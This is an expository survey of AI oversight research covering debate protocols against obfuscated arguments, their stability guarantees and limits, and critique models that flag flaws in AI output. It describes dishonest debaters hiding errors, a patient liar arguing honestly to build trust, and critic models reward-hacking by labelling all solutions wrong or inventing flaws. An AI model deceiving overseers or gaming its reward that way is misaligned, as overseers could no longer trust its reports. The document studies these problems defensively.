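A judge could trust an unrefuted argument more with evidence that the challenger would have found any error. The judge can get that evidence by giving each side extra computing in turn and seeing whether the verdict changes. This can work when extra computing gradually produces better answers, as in a search for the best route. Factoring offers no such gradual progress, because a debater may find nothing until it finds a factor.

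*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes that the challenger invent a similar problem, to which it secretly knows the answer, and put it to a fresh copy of the claimant. In the factoring case, the challenger multiplies two primes it has chosen and asks whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy answers no when the challenger knows there is one, the challenger has caught the claimant pretending to know something it can't work out.

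The challenger must be able to make up a trick question that the copy can't tell from a real one, which isn't always possible. In Bitcoin's proof-of-work puzzles, for example, a computer has to find an input that a scrambling function turns into a number with a particular form, such as a long run of zeros. The only known way to produce such a puzzle with a known answer is to solve it. If the puzzle could ask for any output, the challenger could choose an input first and scramble it to get the output, but real problems don't always allow this.

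A copy could also answer "I don't know" to every trick question. That would count against the claimant only if the trick question were about as hard as the real one, and according to the discussion under the post, nobody knew how to define this similarity usefully. The post leaves open which problems the method could handle.

### Trusting what a model has learned

Experts can often be 90 per cent sure of an answer without being able to give a layperson an argument that justifies so much confidence. They use concepts that took years to learn, and trust them because they have worked before. A model may be in the same position if, for example, it forecasts bus ridership with a rule of thumb that predicted well throughout its training.

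To defend the rule in a debate, the model could claim that the rule worked well on each half of the training data, and invite its opponent to challenge either claim. But an efficient model doesn't keep a record of how the rule performed on each example, so neither debater knows which half to examine. This is the same problem as in the dispute over RSA-2048, and it arises even if both debaters are trying to be honest.

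Barnes and Christiano therefore looked for ways to trust what a model has learned without making it argue for each answer. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* describes a proposal for giving overseers access to that knowledge. A model would help people search for a large body of written claims about the world that seem plausible and would help a person predict the training data. People, or models imitating them, would then use those claims to answer new questions.

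One objection is that people are bad at judging how plausible even simple statements are, and nobody knows how to judge thousands that depend on each other. The later *Notes on Learning the Prior* says that much still needed working out.

### Other schemes that split up questions

Barnes and Christiano expected the same problem in iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a training method that Christiano had proposed. In IDA, a person divides a hard question into easier ones whose answers together settle it, and passes these to copies of a model. Developers then train a new model to imitate the person and the copies working together, and repeat the process with the new model. IDA has no opponent trying to win, but it relies on dividing questions in this way, which is called decomposition.

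In IDA, the counterpart of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer. If the model guesses and gets one wrong, the final answer may be wrong too, even though nearly every part looks fine. An overseer can't always tell such a decomposition from a good one with a correct answer without checking the whole tree. Recursive reward modeling also relies on models to help with parts of a larger task, and a later section considers what happens when people can't check that help.

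## Debate protocols that reject fragile arguments

When neither debater can find an error in a long argument, the debate's rules must determine who wins. Three protocols published since 2023 do this differently. Doubly-efficient debate requires the claimant to write out the whole argument, so a capable challenger can find any error by going through it. Prover-estimator debate and sensitivity-limited debate let the claimant leave most of the argument unwritten, but a claimant whose conclusion depends on every detail will usually lose.

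### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, proposed a protocol with three moves. The claimant writes the complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. The challenger names one step that it says is wrong. The judge reads that step and the earlier steps it relies on, and decides whether it is right. The claimant wins if the step is right or if the challenger has no objection.

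A claimant can safely win by default in this protocol because every step of the argument is written out. The challenger can go through the steps one by one, predicting what a person would say about each. For an argument with T steps, an honest debater's work grows as T log T, only slightly faster than T itself, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge answers a fixed number of questions however long the argument is. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

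One of the paper's examples is a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost a company millions. Lawyers can't read a whole contract carefully every time a model in training produces one. With this protocol, the claimant would have to justify every passage, but a lawyer would read only the passage in dispute.

People often disagree about such questions, so the protocol also has a version for uncertain judgments. Suppose a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and is told to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, the claimant states the probability that a person would call it flawed, say 75 per cent. If the challenger disputes the figure, the judge asks a sample of people, and the claimant wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 per cent.

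Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long argument, so the guarantee is useful only for procedures whose result barely changes when each probability shifts slightly. Averaging a thousand yes-or-no answers meets this condition, but checking whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even does not, because changing any one answer reverses the result.

A fixed number of judgments can still be large. In the published protocol, the judge needs about 20 million samples of human judgment to settle one dispute, even if the result can shift by no more than the largest error in any single probability. Researchers often choose such constants to keep a proof simple, so the theorem is a better guide to how the number of samples grows than to how many would be needed in practice. People give these judgments only during training. Afterwards, the two models still debate each question,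 and users trust the answer if the challenger finds no flaw.

The main obstacle is the length of the full argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that if a model has learned a rule of thumb from its training data, a justification that a person could check might be roughly as long as the training data itself. In software, the claimant would have to document every piece of code thoroughly enough to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

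### Making the claimant find the challenger's mistake

In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate, which lets the claimant leave most of the argument unwritten. The claimant, or "prover", divides the claim into subclaims. The challenger, or "estimator", estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The claimant must then pick a subclaim whose probability is too high or too low, and the two debate that subclaim the same way until they reach a question the judge can answer. If neither side can find a flaw, the challenger wins, because the claimant can't show that any probability is wrong.

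Take again the argument with one false step in 1,000 that neither side can locate. The challenger says that the conclusion is false and gives each step a 99.9 per cent chance of being right. The claimant has to choose a step and say that 99.9 is too low. If the judge finds that the step is right, the claimant gains the difference between 1 and 0.999. If it is the false step, the claimant loses 0.999. The average reward is

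0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

so a hidden error earns the claimant nothing.

Other rewards stop the challenger from denying everything. Before the first division, the challenger states a probability for the main claim, and the claimant receives a small reward that depends on how far the challenger agrees. In each later round, the challenger's probabilities for the subclaims should match its earlier probability for the claim they are meant to settle. If they don't, a claimant who predicted the direction of the mismatch collects a reward. A challenger who lies about the main claim must eventually contradict itself or the judge. Because the rewards grow by a fixed factor each round, an honest claimant then recovers more than it lost earlier.

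Such a protocol works only if the honest claimant has a stable argument, in which small errors in the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. In a ρ-stable argument, an error of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim changes the probability of the main claim by at most ρε. A proof with 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000, so lowering the probability of each step by 0.001 is enough to reject the whole proof.

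An honest claimant can therefore lose with a correct proof. Suppose all 1,000 steps are right, but the challenger gives the same probabilities as before. The claimant gains only 0.001, whichever step it picks. It would have received 0.0625 if the challenger had agreed and the developers had set the rewards for arguments with a ρ of 4.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem. The original measured the challenger's errors using conditional probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true given the answers to the earlier ones. The corrected version uses marginal probabilities, the overall chance that each subclaim is true. Suppose all of 100 steps are right, but the challenger says that exactly one is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one. Its marginal probability for each step is off by only 1 percentage point. Its conditional probability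 for the last step, given that the first 99 are right, is off by 100 points, but it gives only a 1% chance that the first 99 are all right. A test based on the largest conditional error would therefore make the challenger look far easier to catch than it is.

### What prover-estimator debate guarantees

The paper proves two results. Completeness means that an honest claimant does well: if the argument is ρ-stable and the claimant can answer every subclaim correctly, its expected reward over a debate with d rounds is at least

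1 / ρ^(d+1)

however powerful the challenger is. Soundness means that a dishonest claimant does worse. For any claimant, some challenger can hold its average reward to at most

a / ρ^(d+1) + η

where a is the share of questions that the claimant answers correctly, and η is a margin that shrinks as the challenger does more work. Soundness doesn't require stability. If the honest side has no stable argument, the protocol becomes less useful, but lying still doesn't pay.

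An honest claimant's reward can be only slightly higher than a dishonest one's. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest claimant expects a reward of at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A claimant that lies on a fifth of the questions gets at most 0.0031 plus η, so the challenger has to bring η below 0.0008 for honesty to be clearly better. The bound on the challenger's work is proportional to 1/η², which here exceeds 1.6 million.

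The bound also grows exponentially with q, the number of subclaims in each division, because the challenger needs a probability for every combination of true and false answers. It includes a factor of at least 2^(2q), which is about a million for 10 subclaims and about 4 × 10⁵⁹ for 99. The theorem is therefore useful only when the claimant divides each claim into a few subclaims. If q stays small, the debaters' work grows as a fixed power of the length of the question, even when the full written argument would grow as a much higher power. This improves on doubly-efficient debate for long arguments.

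Soundness also holds only on average over many questions. A dishonest claimant may win on a particular question, so a single debate doesn't reliably show whether a report is right. The average reward is more useful to developers, who can compare it with the minimum that an honest claimant with stable arguments would earn. If it stays below that minimum, either training has failed or the claimant has no stable arguments.

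The challenger's strategy depends on the claimant it faces. Game theorists call the result a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (here, the claimant) commits to a strategy and a follower (the challenger) then chooses the best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers update the challenger several times for each update to the claimant, so that the claimant always learns from a well-prepared opponent.

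The proof builds such a challenger by repeatedly correcting whichever probabilities the claimant could exploit. After a limited number of corrections, the claimant can no longer tell the challenger's probabilities from the truth. But each correction requires the true answers, so nobody can run this procedure on an open question. The proof shows that a good enough challenger exists, but developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds it.

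The two models must also know roughly the same things. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a post about the protocol, a reader asked what happens if the claimant knows where the flaw is and the challenger doesn't. Irving replied that the challenger needs to be a similar model with access to the claimant's reasoning or context. A much stronger claimant could make arguments that the challenger could not answer.

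### Limiting how fragile an argument may be

The protocol that Li and colleagues published in October 2026 has a simpler rule. The claimant divides the claim into subclaims and says which are true. These answers must imply the claimant's answer to the original claim. The challenger calculates how few errors would overturn that conclusion. If the argument is more fragile than an agreed limit, the claimant loses immediately. Otherwise, the challenger picks one subclaim at random, and the claimant must defend its answer to that subclaim in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the judge answers the last subclaim, and the claimant wins if their answers match.

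The claim described earlier is true if most of 99 papers are sound and support it. Suppose the claimant says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 entries are wrong. A challenger who doesn't know which entries are wrong can pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of picking a wrong one.

In the earlier case of a bare majority of 50, the challenger must check every paper to be sure, and one random check may have only a one-in-50 chance of finding the error.

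The sensitivity ρ is roughly 4 for the argument from 66 papers and 50 for the argument from 50 papers. The challenger gives each subclaim a weight of zero or more, and any set of subclaims that would reverse the conclusion if all were wrong must have a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible total weight of all the subclaims. With 66 supporting papers, any reversal involves at least 17 of them, so a weight of 1/17 each is enough, and the total is 66/17, or 3.88. In a conjunctive argument, any one false step reverses the conclusion, so every step needs a weight of 1 and ρ equals the number of steps.

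The challenger can also use the weights to decide what to check. Suppose a report's claim about bus ridership holds if the transport office's table is genuine and at least five of nine passenger surveys agree with it. The consultancy says that the table is genuine and all nine surveys agree. The table needs a weight of 1, because the claim fails without it. Each survey needs only 1/5, because five would have to be wrong. The weights total 2.8, so the challenger should check the table with probability 1/2.8, or 36 per cent, and each survey with probability 7 per cent. If the table or five of the surveys are wrong, the challenger has at least a 36 per cent chance of picking something false.

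### Why repeating the debate is enough

If the claimant's main answer is false but follows from its answers to the subclaims, some of those answers must be wrong. Correcting them all would reverse the conclusion, so together they have a weight of at least 1. The total weight is at most ρ, and the challenger picks each subclaim in proportion to its weight, so the chance of picking a wrong answer is at least 1/ρ. The claimant then has to defend a false answer in the next round, where the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the chance that the judge faces a false answer is at least

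1 / ρ^d

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, a false claim has at least a 1 in 64 chance of failing in each debate. The challenger can repeat the debate until the claim is very unlikely to survive every time. The full tree of subclaims, with 99 papers at each division, has 99³ = 970,299 endpoints.

The table gives the number of three-round debates needed for a 99 per cent chance of catching a lie, if the claimant reports the same level of support at every division. It uses the exact values of ρ.

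| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest wrong entries if the claim is false | ρ | Debates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 1.98 | 34 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.88 | 268 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.17 | 3,545 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | About 576,000 |

The judge answers one question per debate, so an argument with two-thirds support at every level takes 268 judgments. The claimant answers 99 subclaims in each of the three rounds, for a total of fewer than 80,000 answers over all the debates. The challenger mainly calculates the weights. With only 55 supporting papers at each level, the judge must make 13 times as many judgments, so an overseer who sets a higher limit on ρ must also run more debates.

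A low ρ at each division doesn't help if there are too many divisions. The false argument about RSA-2048 has only two parts at each division, so its ρ is 2. But with up to 1,024 divisions, the chance of catching the lie in one debate could be as low as 1 in 2¹⁰²⁴. The protocol rules this out by fixing the number of rounds in advance. A claimant who needs more rounds than that to reach a question the judge can answer has no valid argument.

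Sensitivity-limited debate and prover-estimator debate cover the same class of arguments, because ρ-stability and a sensitivity of at most ρ are the same condition. Li and colleagues obtain stronger guarantees for this class. Their result holds for each individual question rather than on average, and the challenger can use the same strategy against every claimant. Honesty is then a dominant strategy, meaning a debater does best by following the rules honestly whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than searching for a Stackelberg equilibrium.

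### Why no other protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues proved that when human judgment is treated as a black box, any protocol that checks the same argument needs at least about ρ^d judgments. The example of the 50 supporting papers shows why. Human judges could find all 50 papers sound, which would make the claim true, or exactly one unsound, which would make it false. There are 50 cases of the second kind, one for each paper. A checker that looks at ten papers will miss the unsound one in most of these 50 cases, and must then reach the same verdict as it would if the claim were true.

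The general proof extends this to several rounds. For any plan that consults at most m human judgments, it finds a change in the judgments that reverses the main claim but that the plan notices with probability at most

m / ρ^d

A checker that is right 95 per cent of the time must accept true claims at least 95 per cent of the time and false ones at most 5 per cent. These rates differ by at least 90 percentage points, so the checker must have at least a 90 per cent chance of noticing the change. This requires the number of judgments, m, to be at least 0.9ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. With three rounds, the minimum is 58 judgments for ρ = 4 and 112,500 for ρ = 50.

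The bound counts both the questions the judge answers and the questions the challenger asks itself about what a person would say. A protocol can therefore move work from the judge to the challenger, as doubly-efficient debate does, but can't eliminate it. The bound applies to each argument separately, so a protocol can't beat it on the arguments an overseer cares about by doing worse on others. It assumes that the claimant has already chosen the best available way to divide the claim and that the questions at the ends of the branches are all different.

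In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed protocols with a single claimant and no challenger, to avoid relying on two equally able models, one of them truthful. If the conclusion would survive errors in 1 per cent of the human answers, the judge needs to check on the order of 100 answers. More efficient checking is possible when the answers have a known structure. If they follow a simple algebraic formula, one check can be enough. Any database can be converted into this form, but Li and colleagues doubt that human judgment can be, since that would be like reading the code behind a person's opinions. They leave open whether a weaker structure could help.

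### Correct arguments that lose

Both protocols with a stability requirement can reject a correct argument. Beth Barnes pointed out in her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the requirement excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right. The sensitivity-limited protocol could accept a short proof if the overseer set a high enough limit on ρ, but a higher limit would require more debates.

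Li and colleagues consider the restriction natural for questions that depend on fuzzy human judgment. They think people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on such judgments at every step and fails if any one of them is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the restriction to the sensitivity analysis in a scientific review, where researchers leave out each study in turn to see how much the conclusion changes.

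This works well for a claim like the one about bus fares, where a careful analyst would want several kinds of evidence anyway. It works less well for a claim that a large program has no security holes, which is false if even one function has one. A programmer can make such a claim less fragile by adding tests and safeguards, so that one faulty function alone can't let an attacker in. But this changes the program as well as the argument, and the original program may already have been secure.

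Barnes added that stability and compactness trade off. A claimant may be able to make each division more robust by adding evidence, but this can lengthen the argument. She cares about how quickly the judge learns which debater is dishonest while following the argument down through its subclaims. Irving replied that the claimant must also know the answers to its own subclaims. Without that condition, mathematicians could make almost any argument stable by rewriting it in an algebraic form that no debater could use.

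### Evidence that shares a mistake

The original 2025 version of the prover-estimator paper described a way to make fragile arguments stable. For each question that needs a human judgment, the claimant supplies many independent pieces of evidence, and the answer is the one that most of them support. If each of 11 pieces has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time.

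*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an informal note whose author had not yet shown it to a specialist, examines what happens when the errors are not independent. Suppose that in 10 per cent of cases all 11 pieces of evidence rely on the same flawed source and are wrong together, and in the rest they are all correct. Each piece still has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, so checking them one at a time reveals nothing unusual. But the majority is now wrong 10 per cent of the time, and adding more evidence of the same kind doesn't help.

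Even if the errors in any two pieces of evidence have a correlation of only 0.01, no amount of evidence can reduce random error by more than 100 independent pieces would. This follows from standard statistics and isn't specific to AI.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already acknowledged that nobody can verify independence just by asking for more human judgments, and that the overseer must establish it another way. Independence matters for safety as well as usefulness. A dishonest claimant gains nothing from an unstable argument, but if the overseer accepts a majority vote that relies on independence, a shared mistake can make a false conclusion look well supported. Brown-Cohen and Irving ask whether a person given three pieces of evidence could tell if they are independent.

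As a partial defence, the note suggests that an overseer could use a claimant's past debates to estimate how often its pieces of evidence fail together, and refuse to rely on majorities when the worst case is too bad. This requires a long record, and a patient liar could argue honestly until the record looked good. The overseer could also let the debaters argue about whether the evidence is independent, but they would need further evidence for that, which might also share a mistake.

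Sensitivity-limited debate can enforce its rules even if the pieces of evidence aren't independent, but the overseer may need independence to justify those rules. In the 99-paper example, everyone agrees at the start that the claim is true if most of the papers are sound and support it. If all 66 supporting papers use the same faulty data, one check exposes the fault, provided the judge can recognise it. Otherwise, every check passes and the claimant wins with a false claim.

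Human judges can also share a bias. One commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what would happen if people always rated claims with a negative tone as improbable. Irving accepted that a systematic bias could make the answer wrong even if people checked the entire argument, so a shortcut that reached the same answer would also be wrong. He was particularly concerned about organisations that plan to use scalable oversight on AI-generated safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

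Mistaken judgments may do even more harm during training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that start without knowing how the judge decides and have to learn from the verdicts. They construct cases in which the best learner makes d mistakes when every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts can cause a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In other cases, two competing debaters never learn the right answers, while two cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Real training may go better than these constructed examples, but a proof that an honest debater has a winning strategy doesn't show that a model will learn it.

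### How much the results should change minds

Barnes was impressed by the technical work on prover-estimator debate but thought it shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that divide up questions. She said the protocol did not solve the examples in the original post, and she found the paper's title, which refers to "avoiding obfuscation", a bit misleading.

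Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on a related protocol, asked Barnes why she wasn't more persuaded. Many people had assumed that obfuscated arguments would let a liar win, and the new theorem shows that they don't have to. Barnes replied that she had always thought of the difficulty as one of completeness. An overseer can already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to do this without also ignoring honest arguments that look the same.

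She thought the problem might be manageable if obfuscated arguments were rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters can usually find a short, stable argument for what they know. She acknowledged that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But she thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing a translation.

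A better protocol might accept some long, fragile arguments when the debaters understand them well enough to find any flaw. Mathematicians, for example, can often tell quickly whether a proposed lemma is right, even in a long proof that would fail if one lemma were false. Neither prover-estimator debate nor sensitivity-limited debate takes this understanding into account, since both measure an argument's fragility by its structure.

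Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment. He and Brown-Cohen had said that their paper did not settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Irving thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscation, and he hoped to run more debates with people and collect questions designed to provoke it. Barnes wanted those experiments to use well-trained judges and aim for very reliable answers, because a small improvement over a baseline would reveal little about whether honesty wins.

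Pfau suggested testing debaters on whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could describe a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't be enough to expose the lie. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer to readers, and Pfau didn't know what independent evidence for that would look like.

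## Critique models: machines that search for flaws

A critique model, or critic, reads a question and an answer and lists the flaws it finds in the answer. Unlike a debater, it has no answer of its own to defend. The simplest version has three steps:

1. The claimant, usually another model, answers the question.
2. The critic quotes each passage it thinks is wrong and explains why.
3. The judge reads the quoted passages and comments, and decides which objections are right.

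Developers can then use the judge's verdict to grade the answer or train the claimant. The critic finds possible flaws and shows them to the judge, but the judge still has to rule on every objection, including the false ones.

### Summaries with hidden flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this idea at OpenAI. They trained language models to summarise one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story, and to criticise such summaries. Hired workers then looked for flaws in summaries of longer texts. Some worked without help, while others saw up to eight of the model's criticisms, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

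Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their writers had deliberately hidden. Workers found the hidden flaw 27 per cent of the time without help and 45 per cent of the time with it. The number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with help. The share of criticisms that were valid hardly changed (73 per cent without help and 71 with it), so the workers weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

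Workers took about as long with help as without it, and even with help they missed more than half of the hidden flaws. The task takes people about ten minutes at most.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental. They had trained the models only to imitate people, and didn't know whether the trend would continue if they used reinforcement learning to reward a model for answers that judges liked.

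### Knowing that an answer is bad without saying why

A model may be able to detect that an answer is bad without being able to name the flaw. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had a model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. The first method used the model's estimate of how likely each summary was to contain a flaw. The second used a person's ratings of how serious each of the model's written criticisms was. If the first method picks better summaries, the model has relevant information that its criticisms leave out.

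The first method did pick better summaries, and its advantage was about the same for large and small models. It also did better on a logic puzzle, but worse on six-digit addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation. A model might recognise a careless worker's writing style and guess that the summary is flawed without finding the flaw, which is of little use to a judge. The critic that Kenton and colleagues trained for debate similarly learned to recognise wrong solutions more easily than to persuade the judge that they were wrong.

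### Bugs inserted on purpose

Researchers who train a critic need to know which of its objections are right, but people miss many flaws themselves. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. The contractors described each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and were supposed to check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

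The contractors, who knew what the bug was, then ranked several critiques of the altered program. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, probably because raters disagreed more often when they had no known bug to look for.

CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about fifty minutes on each program. On ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time. The human reviewers made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library involved.

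CriticGPT also invented more bugs than people did. A longer list of objections is more likely to include the real bug, but also a false or trivial one. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance with a search that compared 28 candidate critiques and gave each a bonus for every passage it criticised. With a larger bonus, the critiques caught more real bugs and invented more. They didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because testing each one would have required a separate round of data collection and training.

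Contractors who edited CriticGPT's list of comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own, so they mainly judged problems that CriticGPT had found.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT named a problem, a second look at the answer led to a much lower rating in 24 per cent of cases, so people read about four critiques for each serious problem they confirmed. Without a critique, a second contractor marked down 6 per cent of "flawless" answers as severely. Because the 24 per cent figure covers only answers that CriticGPT objected to, the comparison doesn't show that critiques made people four times as observant.

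### False accusations are cheap too

A critic can write an objection in seconds that may take the judge many minutes to dismiss. The maintainers of curl had this problem with security reports, and a critic can overwhelm a judge in the same way.

Training can worsen a critique model's tendency to reject correct work. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained a model to classify solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong. Most of the solutions in the data were wrong, so the model learned to earn rewards by labelling every solution wrong. The researchers fixed this by training it on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

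How much work the judge has to do depends on two rates. Recall is the share of flawed answers that the critic flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured both on short Python programs written by a model. All the programs had passed the tests shown to that model, and hidden tests determined which were correct. A reviewing model from another company read each program eight times. It flagged 30 per cent of the defective programs and 16 per cent of the correct ones at least once.

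Suppose a city office receives 1,000 such programs, of which 100 are defective, and a judge needs 20 minutes to deal with each flagged program. The critic flags 30 defective programs and 144 correct ones. The judge spends 58 hours on them, or 116 minutes per real flaw, and 48 of those hours go to false alarms.

In general, let s be the share of programs that are defective, r the recall, f the false-alarm rate and m the minutes needed per flagged program. Then

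minutes per real flaw = m × (1 + (1 − s)f / (sr))

The table applies this to 1,000 programs at 20 minutes each. The last column uses twenty readings by models from three families, which together had a recall of 48.2 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 36 per cent.

| Defective programs | Defective programs flagged in eight readings | Correct programs flagged in eight readings | Minutes per real flaw, eight readings | Minutes per real flaw, twenty readings |
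|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 150 | 80 | 31 | 35 |
| 100 | 30 | 144 | 116 | 154 |
| 10 | 3 | 158 | About 1,080 | About 1,500 |

The critic still saves a lot of work. Reading all 1,000 programs at 50 minutes each would take 500 minutes per flaw when 100 are defective, even for a reader who missed nothing. But the critic misses 70 of the 100. The twenty readings find 18 more, and each of those takes the judge about 218 minutes. If models make fewer errors while the critic's false-alarm rate stays the same, each real flaw will take longer to confirm.

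These figures are rough. Dong counts a defective program as caught even if the objection names the wrong fault, which makes the critic look better than it is. But some apparent false alarms may be correct. In related tests on scientific results and data, many supposedly clean items contained real defects that the reviewer had noticed.

Clearer instructions can reduce false alarms. Dong's reviewer sometimes flagged scientific code written for one step of a problem because it did not solve the whole problem. Telling the reviewer which step each program was for cut the false-alarm rate from 68.7 to 36 per cent, but recall also fell, from 87.7 to 72.8 per cent. If a tenth of the programs were defective, the judge's time per real flaw found would fall from 161 minutes to 109.

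Better tools can improve both rates at once. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that its internal code reviewer found more real bugs and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole code base and run programs. OpenAI set it to favour objections worth a developer's attention. According to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025), the reviewer reads every change that OpenAI's staff propose to the company's code, and more than 80 per cent of developers' reactions to it are positive, though those reactions don't measure how many bugs it misses.

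### Objections with a witness

An objection takes less time to judge if it points to something specific. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for ranking models on mathematics that people may not be able to check in full. Every objection must include a witness, such as a counterexample to a lemma or a mistake in a line of algebra. The judge can do only a limited amount of checking, and can uphold the objection, reject it or leave it unresolved.

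A critic can also make an "obscurity claim", meaning the answer is too unclear to check within the budget. The critic must identify the problem, such as an important step without a proof, an undefined symbol or a calculation that would take too long to verify. If the judge agrees, the author loses, just as if the answer had been wrong.

This rule moves some of the work of showing whether a claim is right back to the claimant. A sceptic who doubted the consultancy's private survey could point out that nobody else can see the data, instead of having to run a new survey. The rule can also punish an honest author whose proof is correct but too long for the judge's budget, much as the debate protocols in the last section reject some correct arguments.

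In the contest, eight models each wrote and answered one question in each of 44 branches of mathematics, 352 in all. The organisers dropped a question if another model found an error in its author's answer. The other seven models then attempted each remaining question, which produced up to 2,464 answers. When a critic objected, the two sides could argue for up to five turns each before a panel of models voted. If the panel disagreed, people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided. This took about 90 hours of human work, or roughly two minutes per answer.

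The critic wins if even one of its objections is upheld. This encourages a Gish gallop, since every extra objection gives the critic another chance to win, whereas a similar rule in debate discourages one. Marro and colleagues therefore allow judges to reject a critique that raises too many objections. No critic tried a Gish gallop, so the experiment didn't test this safeguard.

The resulting rankings agreed well with the models' scores in mathematics competitions. They barely changed when a much weaker model, GPT-3.5, replaced the human judges. Marro and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to estimate who was right. It agreed with 88 to 96 per cent of each model's critiques, although the models' answers were right from 16 to 99 per cent of the time. A model that is poor at solving these problems can therefore be a useful critic or judge.

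These results come from mathematics, where an error usually has a witness, unlike the omission of the strike from the bus report.

### Grading the critique

A critic can give the right verdict for an invented reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found this weakness in their own training method. Their verifier reads a proof, lists any problems and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and a human expert's.

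Suppose an expert gives a proof a score of 0.5 because it omits a case. A verifier that also gives 0.5, but flags a correct step instead, gets the full reward. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the problems the verifier reported existed and justified its score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the second model's grade, so a verifier that invented every problem it reported would get no reward.

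The average grade of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs stayed as accurate as before. But the second model assigned those grades, and the verifier was trained to get high grades from it, so the true improvement may be smaller.

Checking a named problem is easier than finding one, so Shao and colleagues could also automate the labelling of new proofs:

1. The verifier writes several independent critiques of a proof.
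2. The second model checks each critique that reports a problem several times, and the majority decides whether it is valid.
3. If enough of the harshest critiques are valid, the proof gets their score.
4. If no critique identifies a real problem, the proof gets full marks.
5. Otherwise, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Automated labelling entirely replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and quality checks found that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments. According to human experts, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The second model can also make mistakes, and the next section considers what happens when critics need to be checked by other critics.

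Yang and colleagues limit the effect of a single bad critique by averaging. Their verifier writes 16 critiques of each solution, and the share with a verdict of "correct" sets the solution's weight in a vote on the final answer. For the larger of two models, this gave an accuracy of 63 per cent, compared with 61.8 per cent for a simple majority vote. The researchers trained the verifier on critiques written by a model that could see the correct solution, and kept only those with the right verdict. That filter would also keep a critique that gave an invented reason for the right verdict.

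### When a second model helps

Two reviews by the same model tend to find the same errors, so a second review by a different model might find more. *When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 64 of the errors between them. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85.

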